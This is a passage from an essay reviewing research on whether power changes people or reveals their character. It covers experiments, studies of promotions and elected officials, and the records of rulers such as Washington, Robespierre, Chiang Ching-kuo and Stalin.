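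Joosten and colleagues also tested in both studies whether power alone widened the gap between people with strong and weak moral identities, as DeCelles and colleagues had found. They could not distinguish the effect from chance in either study. They had not expected power to make people with a strong moral identity more helpful, reasoning that helping is easy and socially approved, so such people would already do it. That is plausible, but it means that DeCelles and colleagues' finding about selfishness may not extend to helping.

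### Helping when others can see

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. The experiments made people feel powerful for a short time and then measured helping, donating, cooperating and similar behavior. On average, power had no significant effect. This was true both of experiments that gave people a role or control over resources and of those that asked them to recall or imagine having power.

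Zhu and colleagues didn't compare people of different character, so this average could hide a split like the one DeCelles and colleagues found. They did compare behavior that other people could see with behavior that nobody could see:

| Could others see the behavior? | Number of effects | Average effect of power, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
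| No | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Unclear | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

Power made people much more helpful in public and perhaps less helpful in private, as one would expect if constraints matter more than character. Similarly, mayors in Brazil who faced re-election avoided the kinds of misconduct that voters would notice. A track record consists mainly of what others have seen, so it would show powerful people at their most helpful.

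But the result depends on very few experiments. Four of the ten public effects come from a master's thesis by Yang Chi and a journal article by Yang, Liu and Chen, both from 2018. The two works have almost the same title and identical group sizes, so Zhu and colleagues seem to have counted the same two experiments twice. Zhu and colleagues also recorded different effects for what appears to be one of these experiments, 0.94 in one entry and 1.89 in the other. The remaining six effects average about 0.6, so the result is positive even without the duplicates, but all six come from two papers.

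Five of the thirteen private effects also appear in the table as negative numbers that fall outside their own confidence intervals. One is −0.50, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.89. Either the effects or the intervals must have the wrong sign. The simple average of the thirteen effects is about −0.4 as printed, but it would be about +0.1 if those five were positive. The minus signs are probably right for at least two of the five, because those two come from an article by Wang and colleagues whose title describes powerful people as cooperating less when treated unfairly. The title also suggests that they cooperated less partly because of the unfair treatment, not only because they were alone.

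Half of the public effects came from experiments in which the request also stressed how helpers would benefit. Across the whole meta-analysis, such requests made powerful people more helpful by 0.72 standard deviations, almost as much as being seen did. This makes it hard to tell whether power made people care more about their reputation or about benefits to themselves.

The desire for a better reputation probably doesn't explain everything. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked only at behavior that could not improve the helper's status. It found that gaining power encouraged helping more than gaining status did. But gaining status might itself affect how much people help, so the comparison is not neutral.

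### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better experiment could first measure participants' honesty with both a personality test and the cheating tasks that Thielmann and colleagues used. Some weeks later, the researchers would randomly give some participants control over other people's pay, for long enough that flattery and habit could have an effect.

An experiment could give every leader one follower throughout, with the same options for dividing money with that person. Some leaders would then gain more followers and larger prizes outside that pairing. Bendahan and colleagues suggest a similar design. If leaders who gained power started treating their original follower worse, neither larger prizes nor harm being spread across more people could explain the change. The researchers would also need to record how much leaders took, to see whether selfish people became greedier, and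 to publish the decisions of a random half of the leaders.

Testing whether power changes how well honesty predicts good conduct would require a large experiment. If the correlation were 0.3 among people with little power and 0.5 among people with a lot, researchers would need about 550 leaders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 168 leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, the chance would be about one in three.

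If power reveals character, the difference in behavior between honest and dishonest leaders should grow as they gain power, and the most honest should treat their original follower as well as before. If power changes people, even honest leaders should gradually treat that follower worse. If constraints matter most, leaders whose decisions are published should behave much better than those whose decisions stay secret, and honesty should make the biggest difference in the secret group.

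## What happens to people who win office or promotion

Employers and voters give people real power, often for years and over far more money than any experimenter could offer. They don't choose these people at random, so selection effects are hard to rule out. Some researchers address this by comparing people who won power almost by luck with people who just missed it. Others measure people's traits before any of them has power, then follow them over time.

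### Narrow winners and losers in Zambia

Enemark and colleagues (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election and had them play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return favors. In a typical game of this kind, similar to the one Bendahan and colleagues' students played, a player can return money to a partner who trusted them with it, and a reciprocal player returns more to a partner who sent more. The researchers found that holding office made politicians more reciprocal.

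A candidate who wins by thirty points probably differs from the loser in many ways, such as charm, money or willingness to buy votes. But chance events such as rain can decide a race won by a dozen votes, so across many close races the winners and losers should have been much alike on average before the vote. A later difference between them should therefore come from what happened afterwards. Ferraz and Finan used the same reasoning to study Brazilian mayors who had barely won or lost re-election.

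The method compares winners with losers, however, and losing may change people too. Someone who spent their savings on a campaign and lost by ten votes might become less inclined to do favors. The result is also an average, so it can't show whether the politicians who were most reciprocal before the election remained so afterward.

More reciprocity is an improvement in much of politics, but it can also make corruption easier. A councillor who votes for another ward's road this year may need that ward's vote for a clinic next year, and no court will enforce the deal. A builder who pays an official for a contract also has to trust the official to deliver it, because no court will enforce a bribe. Enemark and colleagues count both vote trading and the corrupt sale of public resources among the exchanges that need reciprocity. An official who never returned favors would be hard to bribe but would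 also get very little done. Whether office changed these politicians for better or worse therefore depends on who was doing them favors.

Fong's *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress* suggests that members of the US Congress return favors partly because they want to, not only because they expect to benefit. Fong found signs of this in a survey experiment, in how members responded to committee assignments, and in the behavior of members near the end of their careers, who have little use for future favors. The study doesn't show whether members developed this preference in Congress or arrived with it.

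How a leader got the job may also matter. In a laboratory study, Drazen and Ozbay propose reciprocity as a reason elected leaders show more concern for others than appointed ones do, since elected leaders owe their position to the people they govern. If so, someone who gains power suddenly through a coup or a colleague's death would feel no such debt to the public, but might feel a strong one to a few backers.

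Researchers can also rule out prior differences in character as an explanation by comparing the same people before and after they take a new office. Portmann, Stadelmann and Eichenberger (2017) studied Swiss politicians who moved from the lower house of parliament to the upper house between 1996 and 2014. After they moved, the politicians followed their constituents' wishes more closely and their party's less, as the Swiss public expects of members of the upper house. This may reflect the new office's incentives rather than a change in character, and the researchers favor that explanation.

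### How promotion affects personality

Few promotions are decided almost by chance, as narrow elections are, so researchers who study promotions need another way to choose a comparison group. In *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used national surveys in the United States and Australia that measured the same people's personalities three times. They identified employees who supervised nobody at the first survey but supervised someone at the second and third. They matched these new leaders with people who supervised nobody at any of the three surveys but had seemed about equally likely to be promoted, based on their age, sex, education, pay and personality at the start.

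The researchers expected new leaders to become more conscientious, meaning more organized, dependable and hard-working, and also more emotionally stable. Only the first prediction held up:

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| New leaders / matched employees | 90 / 161 | 431 / 818 |
| Time between surveys | about 10 years | 4 years |
| Effect on conscientiousness, in standard deviations | 0.37 | 0.12 |
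| Effect on emotional stability, in standard deviations | 0.10 (could be chance) | −0.02 (could be chance) |

An effect of 0.37 would put the average new leader at about the 64th percentile of similar people who weren't promoted, and an effect of 0.12 at about the 55th. The Australian sample was five times as large, so the smaller figure deserves more weight. New leaders in Australia also reported more demanding work, which statistically accounted for their rise in conscientiousness. Li and colleagues think that people who have to be organized at work for years eventually become organized people.

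*Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2023) compared 2,683 people who became leaders during a long-running German survey with 33,663 who did not. After becoming leaders, people grew less conscientious, less extraverted and less willing to take risks, while their self-esteem rose.

Much of the difference between leaders and other people, though, existed years before the leaders took charge. Future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious, trusting and willing to take risks than other people. A single survey of leaders and non-leaders could not have identified these selection effects.

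Future leaders also became even more extraverted, open and willing to take risks as the promotion approached. According to *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an article in the magazine of Adlershof, the Berlin science park where Asselmann worked, nearly all the traits that rose before promotion fell again afterwards. Some of what an employer takes for a candidate's personality in the year before a promotion therefore won't last.

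This rise and fall could partly reconcile the two studies, although Asselmann and colleagues did not report conscientiousness among the traits that rose as promotion approached. Suppose someone's conscientiousness is 5.0 on a seven-point scale long before a promotion, 5.3 just before it and 5.1 a few years later. Comparing the last score with the first shows a rise of 0.1, while following the person from the promotion onward shows a fall of 0.2.

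The studies also differed in whom they counted as leaders. The American and Australian study counted anyone who supervised someone, whereas the German study followed people into management positions. A new shift supervisor may gain much less freedom from oversight and routine work than a new executive. Li and colleagues also included only people who were still supervisors at the third survey. Anyone who lost the job by becoming careless after promotion would have dropped out of the group, which could make the effects of leadership look better than they are.

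Disagreements like this are common in research on how life events affect personality. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) compared four earlier reviews and found that no effect of an event on a trait appeared in all four. Only five effects appeared in at least three, and none of those involved promotion. The paper's own study followed 623 people, who rated themselves and were also rated by up to three acquaintances each. The effects varied with people's age, the time since the event, and whether the ratings came from the people themselves or their acquaintances.

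Both studies of promotion relied on self-ratings, which is a particular problem here because getting promoted might persuade people that they must be hard-working. Li and colleagues reply that new leaders would then have rated themselves as calmer too, and they didn't. This is a weak defense, because someone in a more stressful job can believe they work harder and still notice that they are moodier.

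Neither study measured honesty, and conscientiousness is a poor substitute for it, since a well-organized person can still embezzle. Agreeableness is closer to what people mean by kindness, and Li and colleagues found no detectable effect of promotion on it. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary promotions, though people who have become less kind may not notice the change in themselves.

### Whether dishonest people are more likely to rise

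Future leaders in Germany stand out mostly for attractive traits. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2022) studied a more worrying trait, dominance, which means being forceful and assertive with others. Their questionnaire included statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way." They tested whether dominance predicts dishonesty better than power does, in five studies with a total of 1,366 people.

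In the first study, students rolled a die twice in private and received raffle tickets based on the total they reported. More dominant students reported higher totals (a correlation of 0.26). In the second study, employees in various industries rolled a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for a well-paid follow-up study. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so participants could qualify only by lying, and 35% did. Employees with power at work were more likely to lie, as were dominant employees.

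The third and fourth studies measured dominance at least a week before assigning power at random. In the third, students who became managers of an imaginary art gallery were slightly less inclined to excuse dishonesty than those who became their assistants. In the fourth, working adults who had written about having power cheated no more on puzzles than those who had written about lacking it. Dominant people excused dishonesty more in the third study and cheated more in the fourth, but the link with cheating became too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers accounted for how motivated people were to do well.

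In the fifth study, 664 members of local Facebook groups answered questions about breaking Covid-19 lockdown rules. Supervisors admitted to more rule-breaking than other workers, by about 0.19 standard deviations. They were also more dominant by 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for the powerful employees in the second study.

Kim and Guinote suggest that powerful people may be more dishonest because dominant people seek and get power, not because of the power itself. Their main evidence is that the link between power at work and dishonesty was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for dominance and felt prestige. But the link shrank by only about a sixth in both the second and fifth studies, which moved it from just inside the usual threshold for significance to just outside. Dominance therefore explains a small part of why powerful people were more dishonest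 in these studies, and something else, possibly power, explains the rest.

Being in charge may also have made people more dominant, since both workplace studies measured dominance and position in the same survey. The experiments that assigned power at random avoid this problem, but they can show only whether dominant people like having power more, not whether they are more likely to get it. In the art gallery study, dominant students enjoyed being the manager and disliked being the assistant.

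The studies are more useful for judging whether better people remain better under power. Kim and Guinote found no clear sign that power changed how strongly dominance predicted dishonesty, apart from a hint in the lockdown study. The differences between people persisted under power, but they did not widen as they should if power reveals character. The researchers think this may be because dominant people already get their way without a formal position, so a promotion changes less for them.

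### Disagreeable people and power at work

Evidence on who rises is better when researchers measure personality before careers begin. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, contacted two samples, of 457 and 214 people, who had taken personality tests as American university or business school students about 14 years earlier. They asked how much influence each person now had, how far they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked. For the second sample, 540 coworkers also provided ratings.

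Extraverted students had more power 14 years later, with a standardized effect of about 0.25 in both samples. Disagreeable students had about average power, and the effects (0.05 and 0.02) could easily be due to chance. This was true for men and women and in large and small organizations. Being disagreeable gave no detectable advantage even in workplaces that people described as harsh and selfish.

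Coworkers' ratings of behavior suggest why disagreeable people had about as much power as others. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less, and the two associations roughly cancelled out.

These results fit better with Kim and Guinote's than they first seem to. In both studies, forceful behavior was associated with power. Someone can be forceful without being selfish, and many of the dominant people who rise may be more like Anderson and colleagues' extraverts than their bullies. Assertiveness seems to be what helps people get promoted, and some assertive people are also dishonest.

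If organizations promoted people for their character, disagreeable people should have ended up with less power, but they didn't. In the earlier example of a committee choosing among ten candidates, ordinary promotion would select for kindness no better than picking someone at random. An executive's rise through the ranks therefore gives a board no evidence that the executive is decent.

Anderson and colleagues also conclude that, since nastiness doesn't help people get power, nasty behavior by powerful people may be a product of having it. Their data give little support to this. They measured personality again at the end of the study, and disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power had made people disagreeable, the powerful should have been more disagreeable by then. The powerful may have changed without noticing it. Or they may not have changed, and bosses who bully people may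 be easier to remember than subordinates who would do the same if they could.

Only about a third of the people contacted for the first sample replied, and those whose careers had gone badly may have been less keen to do so. The respondents had all attended selective universities, so the study shows little about people who rise by other routes.

### Lying and re-election among Spanish mayors

Elections might select for honesty differently from employers, since voters know candidates less well than colleagues do. Janezic and Gallego (2020) tested the honesty of 816 Spanish mayors who took part in a survey. At the end, each mayor flipped a coin in private and reported the result. Only those who reported heads would receive a personal report on the findings. According to The London Economic, about 68% reported heads. If half of the coins landed on heads, more than a third of the mayors who got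 tails lied.

Members of the two largest parties lied more than other mayors, and men and women lied about equally. Mayors who reported heads were 8 percentage points more likely to win re-election. Janezic and Gallego suggested that dishonesty might help politicians stay in office.

The political scientist Erik Gahner Larsen reanalyzed the data on his blog and found that some of the mayors hadn't stood again, so they couldn't have been re-elected however honest they were. Among the 627 who did stand, the gap was 6 points and no longer statistically significant. The original paper had reported that the link held in this group, but it held only in a model that also let the effect vary with how close the previous election had been. The journal declined to publish Larsen's criticism, on the grounds that it added little to the discussion.

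Larsen is right that the study provides no good evidence that lying wins elections, but it provides no good evidence against the idea either, because a coin toss is an imprecise way to detect liars. If 36% of mayors were willing to lie, they would make up only about 53% of those who reported heads, and the rest would be honest mayors who had actually tossed heads. A gap of 6 points between mayors who reported heads and those who reported tails would then mean a gap of about 11 points between liars and honest mayors, with a margin of error from about −4 to 26.

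The reanalysis also gives weak evidence of selection in who stands for re-election. When Larsen accounted for which mayors had stood again, the gap across all mayors shrank from 8 points to 5. This implies that mayors who reported heads were around 4 points more likely to stand again. That difference could be chance, but if it isn't, honest mayors may be leaving politics before voters get to judge them.

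### Power that others can still limit

Everyone in these studies held power that somebody else could restrict or take away, which probably explains some of the more reassuring results. New supervisors may have become more conscientious because their own managers would have noticed if they hadn't. Disagreeable employees gained no advantage because they needed help from colleagues who disliked them. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly address electoral politics, but that disagreeable politicians might also struggle to keep the allies they need. A ruler who no longer needs allies wouldn't have that problem. Anderson and colleagues also leave open whether being disagreeable helps people keep power.

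Most of these gains in power were also small. When Li and colleagues measured leadership by the number of people someone supervised, they found that both conscientiousness and emotional stability rose, but we can't safely assume that the trend continues from a team of thirty to an army.

*Private Returns to Public Office*, by Fisman, Schulz and Vig, compares wealth gains at different levels of office in India. Candidates for parliament have had to disclose their wealth since 2003, which made it possible to compare winners with runners-up. Winners' assets grew 3 to 6 percentage points a year faster, and a similar comparison in very close elections helped rule out the possibility that winners had always been better at making money. The extra growth came from winners who became government ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 points a year faster than those of the losers. If a runner-up's wealth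 stayed flat over a five-year term, a minister's would nearly double at the low end of that range and more than triple at the high end.

Wealth disclosures can't show how much of the ministers' gains was corrupt. They do suggest that studying ordinary members of parliament would have given a misleading picture of what ministers do. But ministers aren't chosen almost at random, so they may have been keener than ordinary members to enrich themselves, or better at it, before they were appointed.

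## What rulers' earlier lives foretold about their rule

India's ministers had more power than other members of parliament, but courts, voters and a prime minister could still stop them. Some national rulers have had nobody above them, so their lives come closer than any experiment to showing what great power does to a person. But nobody tested their honesty before they took power, and most accounts of their early lives date from after they became famous.

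### Why stories about tyrants mislead

Biographies of tyrants are weak evidence that early cruelty predicts tyranny. They often begin with a cruel or resentful young man, but biographers pick their subjects for what they became. To know whether ruthlessness predicts tyranny, one also has to count the ruthless people who never became tyrants.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rulers become tyrants, and that 80% of the tyrants have ruthless pasts, compared with 40% of the other rulers. Then 420 rulers have ruthless pasts, but only 40 of them (about 10%) become tyrants. Ten of the other 580 (about 2%) do too. A ruthless past would be a useful warning, because rulers with one are more than five times as likely to become tyrants, but someone who had read only the lives of tyrants would think it almost proved that a ruler would become one.

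People also retell rulers' early lives to fit what happened later. Two people who had known the French revolutionary Maximilien Robespierre gave contrasting accounts of his youth after he was guillotined in 1794. In a biography published in 1795, a priest who had helped run his school portrayed him as sinister even as a schoolboy. Forty years later, Robespierre's sister Charlotte described him in her memoirs as a gentle young judge who couldn't eat after sentencing a murderer to death.

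Letters, speeches and decisions from before a person took power are much better evidence. The four rulers below left enough of these to show what contemporaries could have known. Each represents a different combination of a good or bad earlier record and good or bad conduct in power, so the four can't show how common each combination is.

### George Washington

Washington's record before he became president was unusual because he had already held great power and given it back. In December 1776, when his army was close to collapse, Congress gave him six months' authority to raise troops, seize supplies and arrest people disloyal to the American cause. He replied that the sword should be "the first thing laid aside" once the country's liberties were secure.

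George Washington had several chances to hold on to power. In May 1782, one of his colonels suggested in writing that he become king, and Washington sent a furious refusal the same day. When unpaid officers discussed defying Congress in March 1783, he talked them out of it. That December he resigned his commission and went home to his farm.

George Washington became president in April 1789 with the vote of every elector. His gain in power was smaller and less sudden than it looks, since the public had watched him command an army for eight years. His power was also limited because Congress controlled the money, the Senate had to approve treaties and senior appointments, and the army had fewer than a thousand men. He left in 1797 after two terms, although the Constitution then set no limit and he could probably have won a third.

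But Washington had the most complete power over the people he enslaved. Pennsylvania law let enslaved people claim their freedom once an owner from another state had kept them there for six months. While living in Philadelphia as president, Washington had his enslaved servants sent out of the state before the six months were up, and told his secretary to find a pretext that would deceive both them and the public. When one of them, Ona Judge, escaped in 1796, he tried for years to get her back. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

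Washington's earlier life predicted how he would behave in power. He had given up power over soldiers and citizens before and did so again, but he also continued to hold people in slavery, as he had since childhood. In Doris's terms, his behavior was stable over time but not consistent across situations.

### Maximilien Robespierre

Robespierre was a provincial lawyer who entered national politics in 1789, at thirty. He argued for giving poor men the vote and Jews equal rights, and contemporaries called him "the Incorruptible" because nobody could bribe him. In May 1791, he persuaded the National Assembly to bar its members, including himself, from sitting in the next legislature. Two weeks later, on 30 May, he asked it to abolish the death penalty, arguing that courts make mistakes and that executions make a people crueler.

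Robespierre returned to parliament in September 1792 and joined the Committee of Public Safety on 27 July 1793. Its twelve members soon governed a country at war with much of Europe and with many of its own citizens. He went in less than a year from holding no national office to sharing power over life and death.

By then he had already demanded the king's execution without trial, while saying that he still opposed the death penalty for ordinary crimes. In June 1794, he pushed through a law that denied defendants a lawyer and left the Revolutionary Tribunal only two verdicts, acquittal or death. The tribunal sent about 1,400 people to the guillotine in Paris over the next seven weeks, more than in the previous fifteen months.

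Robespierre's defenders point out that he was one of twelve committee members, and that parliament renewed the committee's mandate every month. Most of the Terror's roughly 17,000 official death sentences came from courts outside Paris, largely in regions at war. He also kept more than seventy arrested deputies from being tried, and helped get some of the most brutal officials recalled. The colleagues who overthrew and executed him in July 1794 had good reason to blame him for what they had done together. All this reduces his share of the guilt, but he personally urged parliament to pass the June law without delay.

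A letter Robespierre wrote to a friend in July 1789 does contain a warning. After a crowd lynched a royal official, he wrote that the man had been hanged "by decree of the people", and expressed no disapproval. He objected to a secure state killing a helpless prisoner, but not to killing when he thought the people were defending themselves, and once in government he believed he was acting for the people.

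Robespierre's speech against the death penalty was probably sincere, but he later came to think that the circumstances it addressed no longer applied. He stayed honest about money until he died, but that did not protect anyone else. His decision to bar himself from the next legislature was weaker evidence of willingness to give up power than Washington's resignation, because he was giving up one seat among hundreds and could remain influential through the Jacobin Club, the political society where he often spoke.

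### Chiang Ching-kuo

Chiang Ching-kuo was the son of Chiang Kai-shek, who lost mainland China to the Communists in 1949 and moved his government to Taiwan. From 1950, Chiang Ching-kuo supervised the secret police and the army's political officers under martial law. Over the following decades, military courts sentenced more than a thousand people to death for political offenses. His reputation was bad enough that a Taiwanese student tried to shoot him when he visited New York in 1970.

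Chiang Ching-kuo gained power in stages, becoming defense minister in 1965, premier in 1972, party leader in 1975 after his father's death and president in 1978. By then, no parliament, court or rival at home could seriously limit him, and at first he behaved as his record suggested he would. After a protest in the city of Kaohsiung in 1979, military courts imprisoned the opposition's leaders. In 1984, gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence murdered Henry Liu at his home in California. Liu had written a critical biography of Chiang.

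In September 1986, opposition politicians illegally founded a new party, and Chiang refused to have them arrested. He ended martial law in July 1987, six months before he died. He had also ruled out a successor from his own family and chosen a Taiwanese-born vice president, Lee Teng-hui, under whom the country became a democracy.

Admirers say that Chiang had been preparing for political reform since 1972, when he began bringing native Taiwanese into the government. Skeptics think he had little choice. The United States had withdrawn diplomatic recognition in 1979, Liu's murder had angered Congress, the opposition was growing and Chiang was seriously ill. The pressure was real, but it didn't determine the outcome, since China's leaders also faced a growing democracy movement in 1989 and sent in tanks to suppress it.

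In 1970, a ranking of possible leaders by their past conduct would have put Chiang Ching-kuo near the bottom. His case also shows that how historians score a ruler can depend on when the ruler dies. If Chiang had died in 1984, he would look like a man who was repressive both before and after he gained power.

### Joseph Stalin

Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922. The post gave him control over appointments, though it looked administrative. In December, Vladimir Lenin, who was ill and considering who would succeed him, dictated notes on six leading Communists. He said Stalin had "unlimited authority concentrated in his hands" and might not always use it carefully enough. On 4 January 1923, Lenin added that Stalin was too rude for the job and that the party should replace him with someone more tolerant, loyal and considerate.

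Yakov Sverdlov, who shared a house with Stalin in Siberian exile, also complained in a 1914 letter that Stalin was too much of an individualist in everyday life. In 1918, during the civil war, Stalin ordered the shooting of suspected opponents in Tsaritsyn and ignored orders from his superiors until Moscow recalled him. Lenin objected to how Stalin treated colleagues in a weaker position. Stalin's brutality toward enemies did not worry Lenin, who had ordered many executions himself.

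Party leaders read the notes to congress delegates in May 1924, after Lenin's death. Stalin offered to resign, but the Central Committee kept him, partly because two of the other men in the notes, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, were more afraid of Leon Trotsky. Stalin then defeated his rivals one at a time, and by the end of 1929 none could challenge him. Between 1936 and 1940, he had all five other men in Lenin's notes killed. Secret police records list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone.

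Stephen Kotkin, one of Stalin's biographers, doubts that Lenin dictated the notes. Most historians believe he did, and even if someone close to him wrote them, they were circulating years before Stalin became a dictator. Kotkin also argues that few of Stalin's colleagues foresaw a mass murderer, and that the struggle for power and the experience of dictatorship helped make him one. That is compatible with the notes, which correctly predicted misuse of office but not murder on that scale. Getting the direction right is enough for a ranking, but nobody could have foreseen the size of the disaster from Stalin's record in 1923.

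### Five other rulers

| Ruler | Record before power | Gain in power and remaining constraints | Conduct in power | Defenses and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson Mandela (South Africa) | Helped to found an armed sabotage group; 27 years in prison; refused a conditional release in 1985 | Elected president in 1994; strong courts and a coalition cabinet | Obeyed court rulings against him and left after one term | Critics fault his slow response to AIDS |
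| Aung San Suu Kyi (Myanmar) | About 15 years under house arrest for opposing military rule | Led the civilian government from 2016; the army kept control of soldiers and police | Defended Myanmar against genocide charges in 2019, after the army drove out more than 700,000 Rohingya | Defenders say she could not command the army, which overthrew her in 2021 |
| Abiy Ahmed (Ethiopia) | Army officer who helped to found a state surveillance agency | Became prime minister suddenly in 2018; the ruling coalition held nearly every seat | Freed prisoners and made peace with Eritrea, then fought a war in Tigray that may have killed hundreds of thousands | His government says Tigrayan forces attacked first |
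| Juan Carlos I (Spain) | Swore loyalty to Francisco Franco's dictatorship in 1969 as its chosen heir | Inherited wide powers when Franco died in 1975 | Backed free elections, accepted a constitution that removed most of his powers and opposed a coup in 1981 | Skeptics say the monarchy would not have survived otherwise; financial scandals followed |
| Saddam Hussein (Iraq) | Took part in an attempt to kill the prime minister in 1959; oversaw security services after 1968 | Became president in 1979 after years as the real power; few constraints | Had about 20 party colleagues shot within weeks, invaded Iran and killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988 | Supporters credit him with schools and hospitals, mostly from before 1979 |

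Mandela and Aung San Suu Kyi both gave up years of freedom for a cause. This showed their courage and commitment, but not how they would treat people outside their movements. Mandela had given better evidence of that at his 1964 trial, when he said he opposed black domination as well as white domination. But as with Robespierre, it would have been risky to rely on a speech made by someone without power.

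Constraints can hide good intentions as well as bad ones. Juan Carlos's record under Franco made him look less democratic than he proved to be as king. An heir who openly supported democracy would have lost his place, so Juan Carlos's loyal behavior was no evidence of what he wanted.

Abiy received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019 for what he did in his first eighteen months in office. The war in Tigray began thirteen months after the announcement. This timing fits the selectorate theory's prediction that new rulers behave better until they are secure, although a change in his circumstances could also explain it.

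### Whether it matters who rules

Predicting a ruler's character is useful mainly if who rules affects how a country fares. This is hard to test by comparing one leader with the next, because leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy.

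Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 in data covering 130 countries. For each one, they compared economic growth in the five years before and after, and checked whether it changed more than usual for that country. On average, growth neither rose nor fell, as one would expect if good leaders die as often as bad ones. But the changes, both up and down, were larger than usual, with a variance 31% higher than normal. Jones and Olken infer that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make a country about 16% richer over ten years.

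The effect came from autocracies, where the equivalent figure was 2.1 points, and it was strongest in those without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. Ottinger and Voigtländer found the same pattern among European monarchs.

Jones and Olken also tested a version of Acton's claim that power corrupts. If rulers become a little more corrupt each year, economic growth should improve most after the death of a long-serving ruler. But how long a leader had ruled did not predict how growth changed after the leader's death. This is weak evidence against the idea that corruption grows steadily with time in power, because 57 deaths is a small sample and a ruler can become crueler without harming the economy.

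A sudden death may also disrupt a country whoever takes over, and Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, warn that researchers using this method could mistake the disruption for an effect of the leader. Jones and Olken's results mostly held when they ignored the first year or two after each death. Berry and Fowler instead shuffled the order of each country's leaders many times and checked whether the real order matched the ups and downs of growth better than the shuffled ones. It did, and again more so in autocracies.

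The shuffling also shows how easily luck can be mistaken for leadership. When Berry and Fowler randomly reassigned American mayors' terms of office in their data, the fictitious terms still seemed to explain 34% of the variation in employment within cities. Employment rises and falls over several years, so some mayors will seem to have caused a boom even if they had nothing to do with it.

Rulers matter, but it is hard to tell which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much 650 national leaders contributed to growth and could distinguish only about 45 of them from the average. Assuming all leaders were equally good gave more accurate estimates than judging each by the country's growth during their term. Their best method divides a leader's apparent contribution by about six, so a leader whose country grew 3 percentage points faster than expected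 gets credit for roughly half a point. They found that autocrats differ more in quality than democratic leaders do, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, so good autocrats are no easier to identify.

This evidence concerns economic skill, and Easterly and Pennings note that many rulers famous for growth are almost as famous for tyranny. The difficulty of judging a ruler's record probably applies only partly to tyranny, because growth has thousands of causes besides the ruler, whereas Stalin personally signed execution lists. But even several years in the same job reveal little about a leader's economic skill, so a governor's or executive's boast about growth under their management should count for very little.

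### Vetted leaders and outsiders

A long career in politics might be useful even if nobody can accurately predict from it how a person will rule, because parties and colleagues have many chances to reject anyone who alarms them. Mukunda (2011) developed this idea in a doctoral dissertation as "leader filtration theory". When candidates go through the same long selection process, those who remain are much alike, and it makes little difference which of them wins. A leader who bypasses the process may be very different from the other people who could have had the job. If constraints on that leader are also weak, the result can be very good or very bad.

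Mukunda tested the theory on historians' rankings of American presidents. According to Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Does experience really count for leaders?*, the dividing line was eight years in national elective office. Mukunda told Boise State Public Radio (2012) that 19 of the 40 presidents studied counted as unfiltered, compared with at most three British leaders since 1832. Combining that total with the lists that Whitford and Elkind report gives this pattern:

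| Historians' ranking | Unfiltered presidents | Filtered presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 7 | 3 |
| Middle twenty | 4 | 16 |
| Bottom ten | 8 | 2 |

If experience were unrelated to the rankings, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The unfiltered presidents include Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt at the top of the rankings and Warren Harding and Andrew Johnson at the bottom.

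The classification leaves room for judgment, however. Four of the fifteen unfiltered presidents at the extremes (James Polk, Franklin Pierce, John Tyler and Andrew Johnson) had spent more than eight years in Congress. Mukunda presumably counted them as unfiltered because of how they reached the presidency. Tyler and Johnson took over when a president died, and Polk and Pierce were surprise nominees. This is defensible, since none of them had been vetted for the presidency in the usual way, but whoever makes such decisions already knows how each presidency turned out. If all four are counted as filtered, the pattern is weaker but remains. Eleven of the fifteen presidents still classed as unfiltered are in the top or bottom ten, compared with nine of the twenty-five filtered ones.

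Washington also counts as unfiltered, which is odd if filtering is meant to reveal what people are like. He had held little elective office, but no candidate since has given voters better evidence of how he would handle power. A theory that groups him with Harding measures familiarity with politics more than knowledge of character.

The rankings are also questionable because presidential greatness is a contested idea, as *Presidential Greatness and Political Science* observes, and historians tend to remember presidents who fought wars or changed the country. Mukunda also relied on case studies of what other politicians would have done in a leader's place, which is partly guesswork. Whitford and Elkind question the claim that Thomas Jefferson's role in the Louisiana Purchase was minimal. The dissertation's other evidence includes eight unfiltered dictators, generals, executives and scientists,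 but Mukunda picked them because they were highly consequential, which is the same mistake as studying only the childhoods of tyrants.

Interviewed in *The making of a stellar president* (Koch, 2012), Mukunda acknowledged that the number of presidents is small, and said that insiders are the better choice on average but outsiders may be worth the risk in a crisis. This advice is hard to apply because the best and worst leaders can seem very similar beforehand, as Mukunda concedes in *The Tragedy—and Potential Triumph—of Leadership*. A committee looking for a leader like Lincoln therefore has no reliable way to avoid choosing one like Johnson.

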